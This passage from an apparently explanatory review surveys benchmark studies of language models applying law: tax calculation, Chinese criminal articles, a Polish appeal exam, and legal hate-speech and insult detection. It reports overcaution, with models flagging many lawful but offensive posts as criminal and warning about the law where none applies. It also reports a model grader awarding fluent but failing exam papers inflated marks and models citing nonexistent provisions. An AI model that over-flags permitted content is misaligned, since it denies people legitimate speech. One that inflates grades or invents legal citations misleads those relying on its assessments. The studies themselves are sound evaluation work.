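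Blair-Stanek and colleagues wondered whether GPT-3's imperfect memory of the real tax code was interfering with its answers, so they invented statutes using nonsense words. In one, a "rolang" is either a "soultratessly", which subsection (b) defines, or a "parkinse", which subsection (c) defines as a "portle" or a "frestes". GPT-3 restated all this correctly, but then concluded that subsection (b), rather than subsection (c), applied to Alexis, who is a portle. It could not have confused this statute with one from its training data, so at least some of its errors were in the reasoning.

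*LegalBench* covers far more law, with 162 tasks, many of them written by legal professionals. Guha and colleagues tested 20 models on it in 2023. Six of the tasks concern diversity jurisdiction, and the hardest of these has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant. On tasks that supplied a rule and asked for the outcome, GPT-4 averaged 89.9%, Claude-1 79.5% and GPT-3.5 78.0%. On tasks that required a model to recall the law from memory, GPT-4 averaged 59.2%. The two groups of tasks asked different questions, so GPT-4's gap of about 31 points doesn't measure exactly how much supplying the rule helps.

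A grader with legal training also read the three models' explanations. GPT-4's were free of errors 82.2% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Claude-1 and 58.5% for GPT-3.5. In one case, a woman from Nebraska sued a woman from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that there was no jurisdiction because the sum was too small, but it also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, which is the opposite of the rule. Scoring only the verdict would have missed this error.

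### Tax calculations with newer models

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on SARA's 100 tax calculations, which Blair-Stanek and colleagues had left out because GPT-3 handled large numbers badly. The prompt contained all nine statutory sections, the facts and the question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true amount to the nearest dollar.

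The researchers tried three methods. In the first, the model read the statute and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated the relevant rules and facts into a Prolog program, which an ordinary computer then ran. In the third, the researchers supplied their own Prolog translation of the statute and five similar cases, so the model had to translate only the facts.

| Model | Model calculates the tax | Model translates rules and facts | Model translates facts only |
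|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong | 87 right, 8 wrong |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong | 81 right, 13 wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 right, 26 wrong | 38 right, 10 wrong | 40 right, 16 wrong |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong | 86 right, 9 wrong |

If a row adds up to less than 100, the remaining programs failed to run and the system gave no answer. With only 100 cases, each score has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are effectively tied at direct calculation. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

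An exact tax bill depends on many small decisions, including whether someone was married that year, who counts as a dependant and which deduction applies. Small error rates on these decisions add up, so a model can score only 76% even though the answer follows entirely from the supplied text. Most questions under a specification need fewer steps and no arithmetic.

GPT-4.1 improved the most, from 48 to 87, when it no longer had to work through the rules itself. This suggests that it could read the facts well enough but often made mistakes applying the statute to them, although the five example cases must also have helped. But a person has to translate the statute first and revise the translation whenever the law changes.

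A cheaper safeguard is to ask the model twice and accept the answer only if both attempts agree. With this check, GPT-5 gave 73 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and left 18 cases undecided. The check lost 3 right answers and avoided 15 wrong ones.

The number of errors also doesn't measure how serious they are. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each method would cost a taxpayer in overpaid tax and penalties. When o3 calculated the tax directly, its errors cost an average of about $6,400 per case, compared with $530 for GPT-4.1, even though o3 got more cases right.

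Tax law is an unusual test subject. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), which also uses SARA, points out that tax rules are structured and geared to calculation, and that a test on one statute cannot show how a system would handle other fields of law. Criminal codes require less calculation but often have several provisions that could cover the same act.

### Choosing between similar crimes

If a man borrows a stranger's phone to make a call and runs off with it, many legal systems could treat this as theft or fraud, depending on whether the owner meant to give up the phone or only to let him use it briefly. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make such distinctions in Chinese criminal law. They sorted similar articles of the criminal code into clusters, then gave the model a case and one cluster. The model had to pick every article that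 applied, or none if the whole cluster was irrelevant.

GPT-5.2 picked exactly the right articles in 58.57% of the cases where at least one article in the cluster applied. It left out an applicable article in 39.39% of these cases and chose a similar but wrong one in 6.39%. A model that left out applicable articles when following a rule against helping with crime would help with some requests it should refuse.

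Better prompts made little difference. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to identify the rule, match the facts to each element and eliminate the alternatives, its exact score fell slightly, to 55.75%. Worked examples raised the score to 62.53%. *PROSLEX* (2026), a test of which sections of the Indian Penal Code apply to a case, found that language models that explored several lines of reasoning sometimes interpreted the same words differently in each. InLegalBERT, a much smaller model trained on Indian legal texts, named the sections most accurately, at 82%.

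Chen and colleagues had more success with LexGuard, a system they built around GPT-5.2. It works in three stages:

1. The system turns the articles of the code into logical conditions covering the offender, the conduct, the state of mind, the harm, any threshold and any exceptions. It does this once, before it sees a case.
2. GPT-5.2 reads the case twice, once as a prosecutor and once as a defence lawyer. Each time it lists the facts and proposes articles that might apply.
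3. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, compares the facts with the conditions for each proposed article and rejects those that do not fit.

With LexGuard, the exact score rose to 88.71%. The system omitted an applicable article in 9.68% of cases and chose a wrong one in 1.61%. Each case required about ten calls to the model, took nearly two minutes and cost eight cents.

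These figures probably overstate the benefit for ordinary use. In another experiment, the model had to choose articles from the whole criminal code, and Chen and colleagues compared its choices with the articles listed for real court cases. For articles that define specific crimes, LexGuard had higher precision than GPT-5.2 (81% versus 71%) but lower recall (77% versus 81%). Both systems did much worse on the code's general provisions, such as those on repeat offenders and on people who turn themselves in. Precision on these was 23% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for LexGuard, and recall was 46% for both.

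Chen and colleagues also report only three or four cases for each cluster where LexGuard made mistakes. In the smuggling cluster, the system missed the right article in all four. They do not mention giving GPT-5.2 the text of the articles, so some of its omissions may reflect poor recall of the code rather than an inability to apply it.

A solver also cannot correct a misreading of the facts. Chen and colleagues illustrate LexGuard with the case of a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine. The case text mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, which are not criminal sentences. GPT-5.2 nevertheless listed previous convictions, both as prosecutor and as defence lawyer. The solver then confirmed that the article on repeat offenders applied. Its logic was valid, but the article requires an earlier prison sentence, and the case text mentions none.

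Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a model understands the elements, using pairs of cases that differ in a few legally important facts. For example, if the second version adds that the defendant turned himself in, the article on voluntary surrender should apply. Such pairs make it harder for a model to succeed by associating a type of story with a familiar charge. GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right set of articles for the changed case 69% of the time, and LexGuard did so 77% of the time.

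### The Polish appeal-board exam

The tests described so far required the model to choose an article or calculate an amount. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, asked models to write a whole judgment. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B, a small Polish model, on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates read about a dispute and have two hours to decide it and give reasons. The official examining committee marked the models' papers by the same standards as human candidates' papers.

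The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik 8. All three scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. According to the committee, Bielik only repeated provisions that the exam question had cited; Claude misapplied several provisions and cited some that do not exist; and GPT-4.1 relied on the question's citations and added irrelevant rulings. GPT-4.1 also confused the content of a bid with the documents supporting it, and so decided an issue that the case did not raise.

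Unlike the human candidates, the models could search past judgments and an official commentary on every article of the procurement law. They still had to find the relevant law and connect it to the facts. This makes the exam harder than SARA, where the prompt contains only the nine sections that matter.

The same models did far better when Karp and colleagues divided the work into small questions and supplied the rule. An appeal must meet formal requirements, including payment of the right fee, before the chamber considers its merits. For supplies and services, the fee is 7,500 zloty if the contract notice appeared in the national bulletin and 15,000 if in the European Union's official journal. For construction, the corresponding fees are 10,000 and 20,000 zloty. With a simplified version of this regulation in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the right fee in 96% of 101 cases and Bielik in 94%.

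GPT-4.1 averaged about 98% across all the formal questions, though many of them only required it to copy a date or an amount from the case. High accuracy on whether an appeal was late would mean little, because only 4% of the appeals were.

The zero scores are weak evidence about current models because they come from one exam question and one attempt by each model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger systems. Even in 2025, GPT-4.1 was not the best choice for this kind of work. It got 48 calculations right on SARA, while GPT-5 got 76. The difference between the fee question and the judgment is more informative because the same models produced both results. It suggests that a developer would get more reliable answers by giving the model one provision and one narrow question at a time.

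Karp and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case, and asked it to mark the same three papers. It gave each paper 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, and gave Bielik's paper, which had earned 8 points from the committee, a total of 85. The papers were fluent and looked like real judgments, and the committee at first had a favourable impression of them too. A legal test marked by a model may therefore report scores that are far too high.

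### Noticing that a legal category is in play

Most of these tests point the model to the relevant legal issue. SARA's yes-or-no questions name a section of the tax code, the diversity tasks ask whether there is diversity jurisdiction, and LexGuard's main test supplies a short list of possible crimes. A model working under a specification has to identify the issue itself, as in the example of the landlord's "no Section 8" advertisement.

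Most of the issue-spotting tasks in *LegalBench* use posts from Reddit's legal advice forum. In one task, a person receiving support from social services asks why the office wants a year of bank records, and the model must say whether the post concerns public benefits. GPT-4 averaged 82.9% across all the issue-spotting tasks. It scored above 95% on immigration, traffic and estates, but only 70.6% on torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. The questions name the field of law, though, and people who post on a legal advice forum already suspect they have a legal problem.

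Some newer tests give models fewer hints. In *CLaw* (2025), ten models had to find the relevant articles of Chinese law from the facts of a case. Accuracy in reciting statutes correlated with better reasoning about cases (0.61 to 0.70). But Doubao-1.5-Pro, one of the better models at reciting statutes, was worse at finding the relevant ones than some models that recited statutes less accurately, so knowing what a law contains and recognising when it matters are evidently separate abilities.

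*LexIssue* (2026) comes closer to testing the second ability. Models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read a Chinese civil case and list the legal issues in dispute. One version gives them only the instructions, another adds definitions and guidance on reasoning about litigation, and a third shows them five entries from a database of legal issues. Comparing the versions can show whether a model missed an issue because it needed a reminder.

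*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) uses a marking scheme that would suit such tests. Lawyers first record whether an answer raises each issue in a case, such as whether a payment was a business expense. If it does, they then record whether the answer decides the issue correctly. This distinguishes answers that miss an issue from those that raise it but decide it wrongly.

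All these tests begin with a legal dispute, so the prompt itself signals that the law is relevant. None of them checks whether a model can pick out the few requests that involve a legal category from a set of everyday ones. Such a test could include the landlord's advertisement alongside a matching one that asks for "no smokers", which is usually a lawful condition. It would also need many requests that raise no legal question, to measure how often the model warns about the law unnecessarily.

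## Criminal hate speech as a test case

Studies of online hate speech come closer to measuring needless warnings of this kind. Their test sets consist mostly of lawful posts, many of them vile, and the model must identify the few that break a particular law. The legal test is much narrower than the everyday idea of hate speech, so a model that judges posts by how offensive they are will make many mistakes, which researchers can count.

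The same post often falls under two rules. Social media companies have their own policies on hateful conduct, and the EU's Digital Services Act also requires them to assess whether content is illegal. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise has separate rules on hateful content and on following the law.

### The German offence as a formula

Section 130(1) no. 1 of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred with three months to five years in prison. The provision has six parts, which von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, turns into yes-or-no questions:

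- H: Does the post incite hatred?
- V: Does it call for violent or arbitrary measures?
- P: Is it suited to disturbing the public peace?
- G: Is the target a national, racial, religious or ethnic group?
- S: Is the target a section of the population?
- I: Is the target an individual, attacked for belonging to such a group or section?

With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", a post meets the legal test if

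(H ∨ V) ∧ P ∧ (G ∨ S ∨ I).

Under the German provision, a post is criminal only if it involves at least one listed kind of attack and at least one listed kind of target, and is suited to disturbing the peace. According to *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022), German courts find incitement to hatred only when the words can create or intensify hostility towards the group and the speaker intends this. Contempt is not enough, so a post that only sneers at a religion is legal under this provision.

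One of von Cossel's examples is a German post saying that the "German potatoes" are subhuman and deserve to be wiped out and replaced. "Potato" is a derogatory slang word for an ethnic German. The formula gives this result:

1. The post calls for people to be wiped out, which is a call for violence. V is true, so the first condition holds.
2. Section 130 protects majorities as well as minorities. Germans are a national group, so G is true. They also count as a section of the population, because they make up only about 90% of the country's residents. The condition on the target holds.
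3. The condition on public peace fails. Following a German legal commentary, von Cossel reasons that members of the majority do not face a realistic threat of exclusion, so the post is not suited to disturbing the peace in the sense the law requires. P is false.

The post meets only two of the three conditions, so it is not incitement to hatred under this provision. Most people would still call it hate speech, and a platform that bans attacks on any nationality would delete it. The same sentence about a small minority would probably meet all three. Von Cossel describes the case as contested, and a court that understood "public peace" differently could apply the same formula and convict.

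### How much hateful speech is illegal

Zufall and colleagues first checked whether people could apply the law consistently. They asked German prosecutors to judge 156 posts. The posts were invented because the prosecutors would have had to investigate any real post that broke the law. The prosecutors largely agreed with one another. Laypeople agreed very little when they had only the text of section 130, but they were more consistent, and closer to the prosecutors, when they answered a series of simpler questions about the target and the attack.

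The researchers then collected 1,000 German posts, some real and some invented, and had two laypeople label them by answering questions based on the EU's minimum standard for hate speech laws. Only 40 of the posts were punishable. Fewer than 1% of 425 tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting were punishable, so a model that flagged them all as criminal would be wrong about nearly all of them.

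Zufall and colleagues trained a small German language model on these labels in two ways. When it predicted directly whether a post was punishable, it had a precision of 69% and a recall of 28%. When separate models predicted the target and the attack, and a decision tree combined their predictions, precision fell to 41% and recall rose to 43%. The second method found about 17 of the 40 punishable posts instead of 11, but raised more false alarms. Overall, it did slightly better, with an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 0.42 instead of 0.39.

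Incitement to hatred was the hardest part of the law for the separate models to learn, with an F1 score of only 0.11, compared with 0.72 for incitement to violence. The training data had just 14 examples of incitement to hatred and 120 of incitement to violence. People also had trouble recognising incitement to hatred. The two laypeople's agreement on it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa for incitement to violence was 0.56.

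Canadian data show a similar gap between hateful and illegal speech. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) compiled eleven definitions from Canada's Criminal Code, the human rights codes of four provinces and territories, and the policies of five social media platforms. Law students judged 488 posts from existing collections of toxic or hateful language. Only 22 posts (4.5%) met any of the definitions. In a sample of 20 posts from a collection of implicit hate speech, nine had originally been labelled hateful, but the law students found that none met any definition. In one of the posts, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to a person "who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues class this as discriminatory but not as hate speech, which they say must insult, humiliate or dehumanise people because of a protected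 characteristic.

To get enough violations for a test, the researchers had the law students rewrite harmless posts to break a rule. They gave several models the definitions and asked which ones each post violated. Averaged over the definitions, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the violations (its recall), but only 30% of the violations it reported were real (its precision). When it also had to explain its decisions, its precision fell to 19%. GPT-4, which received all the definitions at once and had to explain its decisions, had a recall of 68% and a precision of 44%.

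GPT-4's explanations show how it could go wrong even when given the definition. One post described women as objects that a person could buy. GPT-4 listed several violations, including the Criminal Code's ban on advocating genocide, although its own explanation mentioned nothing worse than disrespect and mistreatment. A law student's notes on the post instead mention wilful promotion of hatred, which is a separate offence. This is scope drift, because GPT-4 took a post bad enough to be illegal in some way and matched it to a crime with quite different elements.

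### Putting the law in the prompt

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had the definitions, so access to the law did not prevent these errors. Two later studies tested how much legal text helps by varying whether prompts included it or how much they included.

In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) took 100 hateful English tweets about immigrants and women. Three experts with training in criminal law, criminology or European law decided whether each tweet was prosecutable under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. They unanimously considered only four tweets prosecutable under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under UK law. Two models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-70B, had to predict how many of the three experts considered each tweet prosecutable.

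When the models had no example cases to learn from, adding the relevant law to the prompt reduced the average error in three of the six combinations of model and country and increased it in the other three. For Qwen2, the error fell from 1.33 to 1.07 points under Italian law but rose from 1.31 to 1.51 under UK law. All these results were worse than those of a program that gave every tweet a score of 0, meaning no crime. That program would have had an average error of 0.76 for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK.

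Example cases helped Qwen2 much more than the legal text did. Its error fell to about 0.7 in all three countries when the prompt included 99 of the experts' decisions but no statute. Korre and colleagues conclude that the models often failed to use the law they were given and relied instead on what they had learned in training.

In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) tested models on 150 of the German posts from Zufall's earlier study, varying the amount of legal detail in the prompts. Some prompts gave only the title of section 130, others gave its text, verbatim or simplified, and the most detailed broke the offence into separate tasks. Models did better with more abstract prompts than with more concrete ones. According to the summary in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026), the models were still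 well behind legal experts and could barely match laypeople who followed the step-by-step questions.

This result is surprising because a statute's text should be more informative than its title. Perhaps the title leads a model to draw on what it has learned about the offence, including how courts apply it, while the text alone makes it focus on words such as "hatred" that have a broader meaning in everyday use. The experiment only compared the prompts' results, so it doesn't establish the cause.

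### How a rule tree works

Rulemapping, the method that von Cossel tested in May 2026, takes the final decision away from the model. It has three stages:

1. A lawyer draws the legal test as a tree, with the overall question at the root and the individual conditions at the ends of the branches. For each condition, the lawyer writes a short guide based on court decisions and legal commentaries.
2. The model reads the post and answers yes or no for each condition, with only that condition's guide in the prompt.
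3. An ordinary program combines the answers using the formula.

Von Cossel compared this with two other methods on Zufall's posts, leaving out 132 on which the two laypeople had disagreed. The simplest method used a prompt containing only the question of whether the post was punishable under section 130(1). The other used a prompt containing the statute, definitions of every element, an explanation of how the elements fit together, and an instruction to work through them in order. Each cell of the table gives precision, then recall.

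| Model | Short question | Law and steps as text | Rule tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35%, 89% | 49%, 69% | 86%, 89% |
| GPT-4o | 37%, 91% | 34%, 99% | 83%, 84% |
| o1 | 34%, 100% | 36%, 100% | 80%, 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28%, 100% | 37%, 93% | 48%, 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 34%, 95% | 37%, 94% | 75%, 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33%, 97% | 29%, 100% | 73%, 14% |

For Mistral Large, GPT-4o and o1, precision rose from 34–49% to 80–86%, and recall stayed above 80%. The other three models did not combine high precision with high recall. DeepSeek V3 still flagged more legal posts than illegal ones, and GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the illegal posts.

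The middle column is the most informative comparison because its prompts contained the same legal material as the tree. Most models still flagged about two legal posts for every illegal one. A model that writes out its own analysis can find that a required condition fails yet conclude that the post is punishable. The tree prevents this by classifying a post as not punishable after a single "no" on a required condition.

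The tree also limits scope drift. It asks the model questions such as whether the target is an ethnic group, and never whether the post is illegal, so the answers depend less on how shocking the post is. Von Cossel's clearest example of this drift is Holocaust denial, which is a crime under section 130(3), a different subsection from the one in the test. With the ordinary prompts, most models flagged posts denying the Holocaust, and sometimes posts that only mentioned it. If a specification referred to illegal content in general, flagging a denial would be correct, though the model would have named the wrong offence. Flagging a mention would be wrong under either subsection.

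Von Cossel attributes the excessive flagging to training data, in which labels for toxic language are much more common than labels for illegal language. In one collection of German tweets, the ratio was about nine to one. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the models' training, so it can't confirm the cause.

The strictness that prevents false alarms also explains the missed posts. The model must recognise all three conditions to flag an illegal post, so one mistaken "no" clears it. A model that recognised each condition half the time, independently of the others, would find only one illegal post in eight, which is close to GPT-5 mini's result. Von Cossel therefore suggests screening large numbers of posts with a short question, checking the flagged posts with the tree, and having a human expert review those still flagged.

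### How good the answer key is

The scores in the table are based on laypeople's labels and cover only posts on which both laypeople agreed, which are probably the easier ones. On a separate set of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, the best precision with the tree was 62%, from GPT-4o, which found eight of the nine illegal posts and raised five false alarms. With the short question it found all nine but raised 16 false alarms, and with the law as text it raised 22. The tree therefore still helped considerably, although with only nine illegal posts, one more miss would lower recall by 11 percentage points.

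The labels also don't quite match the German offence. EU law lets member states add a requirement that the speech disturb public order, and Germany has one, but Zufall and colleagues left it out of their questions because few countries use it. The labels therefore apparently don't account for the condition that decides the "German potatoes" example, and a model that cleared such a post for the right legal reason could be marked wrong.

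Von Cossel's figures imply that about 9% of the 868 posts in the main test counted as punishable, compared with 4% in Zufall and colleagues' training data. The two studies must have derived the final label from the answers differently. This has little effect on the comparison between methods, since all were tested against the same labels, but it makes the absolute figures only a rough guide to how well a model applies section 130. Precision would also be lower on a platform with fewer illegal posts. If only 1% of posts were illegal and the error rates stayed the same, Mistral Large's precision with the tree would fall from 86% to just under 40%.

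### Insult and defamation

German law also has three offences against a person's honour, in sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code. Insult is usually a contemptuous opinion. Defamation is a damaging factual claim that nobody can prove, and intentional defamation is one the speaker knows is false. The 2026 edition of GermEval, a competition for software that analyses German text, included a task to find tweets that fall under these sections. Gnadt and colleagues used its 3,263 labelled tweets, of which about 13% were criminally relevant, to test several ways of giving a model the law.

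The labels are based on six questions. The first three are whether the tweet has a target who can be insulted, whether it disparages that target, and whether it expresses an opinion or a factual claim. For opinions, the other three are used to weigh the target's honour against free speech. They are whether the tweet is a pure insult, whether it contributes to a debate of public interest, and whether its main aim is to offend.

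The results can look strange if judged by tone. A tweet calling a named person a "red blockhead" counts as criminally relevant, but a tweet saying that "such journalists" will be hanged in the summer does not, nor does one that reads only "Sick rabble!" The tweet about hanging is the most alarming of the three, but it is a threat rather than an insult. The competition had separate tasks for calls to action and approval of violence, according to KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (2026).

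Gnadt and colleagues gave four openly available models either the titles of the sections, a short description of the law, all six questions in one prompt, or each question in a separate prompt. In the last version, a program combined the answers, much as in Rulemapping. The models' mean macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for criminal and non-criminal tweets) was 0.53 with the titles, 0.57 with the description, 0.56 with all the questions together and 0.59 with separate questions. Unlike Ludwig and colleagues, they found that more concrete legal information usually helped.

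Asking separate questions helped much less here than in von Cossel's study. For Gemma-4 26B, the best of the four models, macro-F1 was lower with separate questions (0.69) than with all of them in one prompt (0.72). The two studies used different offences, models and guidance, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they test nearly the same idea, and the smaller effect here is a reason not to expect Rulemapping's improvement for every offence.

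In its best run in the main experiments, Gemma-4 26B caught 74% of the criminal tweets with a precision of 45%. The other models caught between 43% and 74% in their best runs. Gnadt and colleagues consider such systems suitable for choosing which posts a person should check, but not for moderating without supervision. When they trained the much smaller Gemma-4 E4B on labelled tweets, its precision rose to 70%, but it caught only 43% of the criminal ones.

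The study also tested an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. Given only the section titles, it had a macro-F1 of 0.44, slightly below the roughly 0.47 that a program would get by never flagging anything. Given separate questions with eight labelled examples each, it reached 0.72, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the examples. The study turned off the open models' reasoning modes and limited GPT-5.5's output to 16 tokens, or a few words. Late-2026 models that can reason before they answer may do considerably better. None of the other hate-speech studies tested a model as recent as GPT-5.5.

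No model can complete the scheme's assessment of a tweet that makes a factual claim, such as that a named official took bribes. A court would need evidence about whether the claim is true, and the tweet doesn't contain it. The assessment therefore stops at the third question, and Gnadt and colleagues treat such tweets as not criminal. As a result, their test mainly measures how well models recognise insults, even though two of the three sections concern factual claims.

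### The cost of a tree

Von Cossel's tree took a legal researcher about three hours to build and another four or five to improve, using around 50 trial posts. The researcher had experience of modelling rules but had not specialised in section 130. A day's work is little for a platform that checks thousands of posts against one provision. A developer whose specification refers to "applicable law" would have far more to do, because the tree covers one clause of one subsection in one country, and section 130 alone has seven further subsections. Someone also has to revise a tree's guidance when a court changes how it reads a condition, though the structure makes the relevant passage easy to find.

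The developer also needs labelled cases to find out whether a tree works with a particular model. In the table, the same tree was useful with GPT-4o and nearly useless with GPT-5 mini. These cases take a long time to label. Korre and colleagues' experts each needed about ten hours to study three countries' laws and judge 100 tweets.

Experts also disagree. In that study, their average kappa was 0.43 for UK law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.19 for Greek law. One tweet read "Deport them all!" with a hashtag about building a wall. Two experts saw no clear racial motive, but the third considered when the author posted it and the political dispute over the wall on the Mexican border, and judged it prosecutable. When experts differ this much, a model's score partly reflects whose opinion the researchers used as the correct answer. A tree can show which condition the experts disagree about, but whoever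 writes the guidance still has to choose between their views.

Von Cossel is affiliated with a Max Planck Institute and with the Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method, and the experiments used the company's proprietary software. Von Cossel has published every model's verdict on every post, so others can check the scores, and any programmer could build a similar tree. But a designer could unintentionally favour a method when choosing the guidance and trial posts, so a test by researchers with no stake in the company would be stronger evidence.

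### What may carry over to other categories

Von Cossel expects the method to transfer to other fields of law, because civil-law systems generally apply a statute by checking its elements against the facts, and thinks it may work better in fields with more precise rules. The study tested only one offence, but LexGuard, the system that Chen and colleagues built for Chinese criminal law, offers some support. It also used a program to combine the conditions in the final step, and it made fewer mistakes than the model alone.

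The method should suit categories whose elements a model can check from the text. For the Sacramento landlord's "no Section 8" advertisement, the questions in a tree could be whether the text advertises housing, whether it states a preference about tenants, and whether the preference concerns a characteristic on California's list. The method is less suitable where the answer depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether an accusation is true. It also doesn't help a model recognize that a legal category is relevant, because someone has to select the tree before the model can answer its questions.

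The models' tendency to flag too much may not carry over either. Hateful posts contain slurs and threats that make them look illegal, whereas the landlord's request looks harmless. A model is therefore more likely to miss the problem than to wrongly flag one. In Chen and colleagues' test on similar Chinese crimes, GPT-5.2 left out applicable articles far more often than it chose wrong ones. A rule tree might not reduce these omissions and could increase them, because each added condition gives the model another chance to answer "no".

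## When the legal text has no single answer

The three experts who disagreed about the tweet "Deport them all!" had read the same words and the same statutes. Legal language often allows such disagreement. In 1958 the philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave what is still the standard illustration, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle the matter. Legal words have a core of plain cases and a fringe of unsettled ones, a feature Hart later called open texture. Someone drafting a park rule in 1958 would not have had electric scooters in mind, and Hart thought open texture was unavoidable because drafters have to use general words for situations they cannot foresee.

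Hart concluded that a judge deciding a fringe case has to make a choice that the word's meaning does not determine. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied that even the core cases are less certain than they seem. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary's definition, but a vehicle ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe may not apply to it.

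Most of the tests described so far had an answer key, but a model that has to apply the category "illegal discrimination" to real requests will also meet cases without one.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Legal text sometimes has no single answer because its words are vague or ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes the two. A vague word such as "tall" has one meaning without an exact boundary, while an ambiguous word such as "harmful" has several meanings, since harm can be physical, emotional or reputational. Many words are both. Knowing more English won't reveal the height at which a person becomes tall, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

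Lawyers also disagree about how to read a text whose words are fairly clear. Textualists follow the words' ordinary meaning, and purposivists give more weight to what the legislature was trying to achieve. Other judges may put earlier decisions ahead of both. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the victim was "physically restrained", for example by being tied up. The appeals court had already held that physical restraint doesn't require physical contact, and it upheld the longer sentence. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but also asked three chatbots what the phrase ordinarily means. All three answers described physical force or a physical barrier. Nobody disputed the facts, and the answer depended on whether precedent or ordinary usage came first.

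A model has a method of deciding cases even if nobody chose it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on professional judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for a party did not. Law students had behaved the same way, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

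Finally, a question may be open only because no court with enough authority has answered it yet. Until one does, lawyers have to predict the answer. For example, a landlord's lawyer in California had to predict whether housing vouchers counted as a "source of income" until the 2010 ruling, when the lawyer could look it up.

### What to measure instead of accuracy

Suppose 60 of 100 judges would apply the park rule to an electric scooter and 99 would apply it to a lorry. If a tester treats the majority view as correct, a model that answers "banned" to both gets full marks, although it has missed the main difference between the cases. A better target for the scooter is the split among the judges, about 60 to 40.

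A tester can also check whether a model's probability estimates are calibrated. If the model gives each of a hundred acts a 70% chance of being illegal, and courts later find about seventy of them illegal, those estimates are well calibrated. This test suits questions that courts will eventually answer, but the rulings may take years.

Stability is easier to test. A model that changes its answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning cannot be following the law in both cases. But stability alone proves little, because a model that outputs "banned" for every question is perfectly stable.

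Ordinary accuracy can mislead even when courts have decided every case. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether its aim was legitimate and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 followed these steps in well over 90% of cases, even when the prompt did not mention them. But its accuracy reflected the more common outcome in the data rather than the legal test.

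### Asking models for the ordinary meaning

Newsom had first consulted a chatbot a few months before *Deleon*, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* A landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden, and his insurance covered only "landscaping". Newsom found the dictionary definitions unhelpful and asked ChatGPT, whose answer was that installing the trampoline could be part of landscaping. The court decided the case on another ground. Newsom argued for using such models because they were trained on text ranging from novels to comment threads, and so should reflect how ordinary people use words.

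Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, tested how easily this kind of answer changes. They put Newsom's question about the trampoline to Ministral-8B, a small open model, and it also counted the work as landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that installing a trampoline is not typically landscaping. When they asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained", instead of asking for its ordinary meaning, the model's list included feeling emotionally held back. They present this only as a proof of concept because they searched for wordings that would change the result, used one small model and took one sample per prompt.

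Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran a much larger test with 15 models. They used 138 insurance scenarios from an earlier project, which had shown them to more than 1,300 Americans, with about 30 people seeing each one. In one scenario, a satnav breaks in a minor accident, and the question is whether it counts as a car "accessory". The researchers asked each question in nine ways. Some versions only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or offered two labelled options. Others asked whether the model agreed, or whether it disagreed, with a statement that the person was covered or was not covered.

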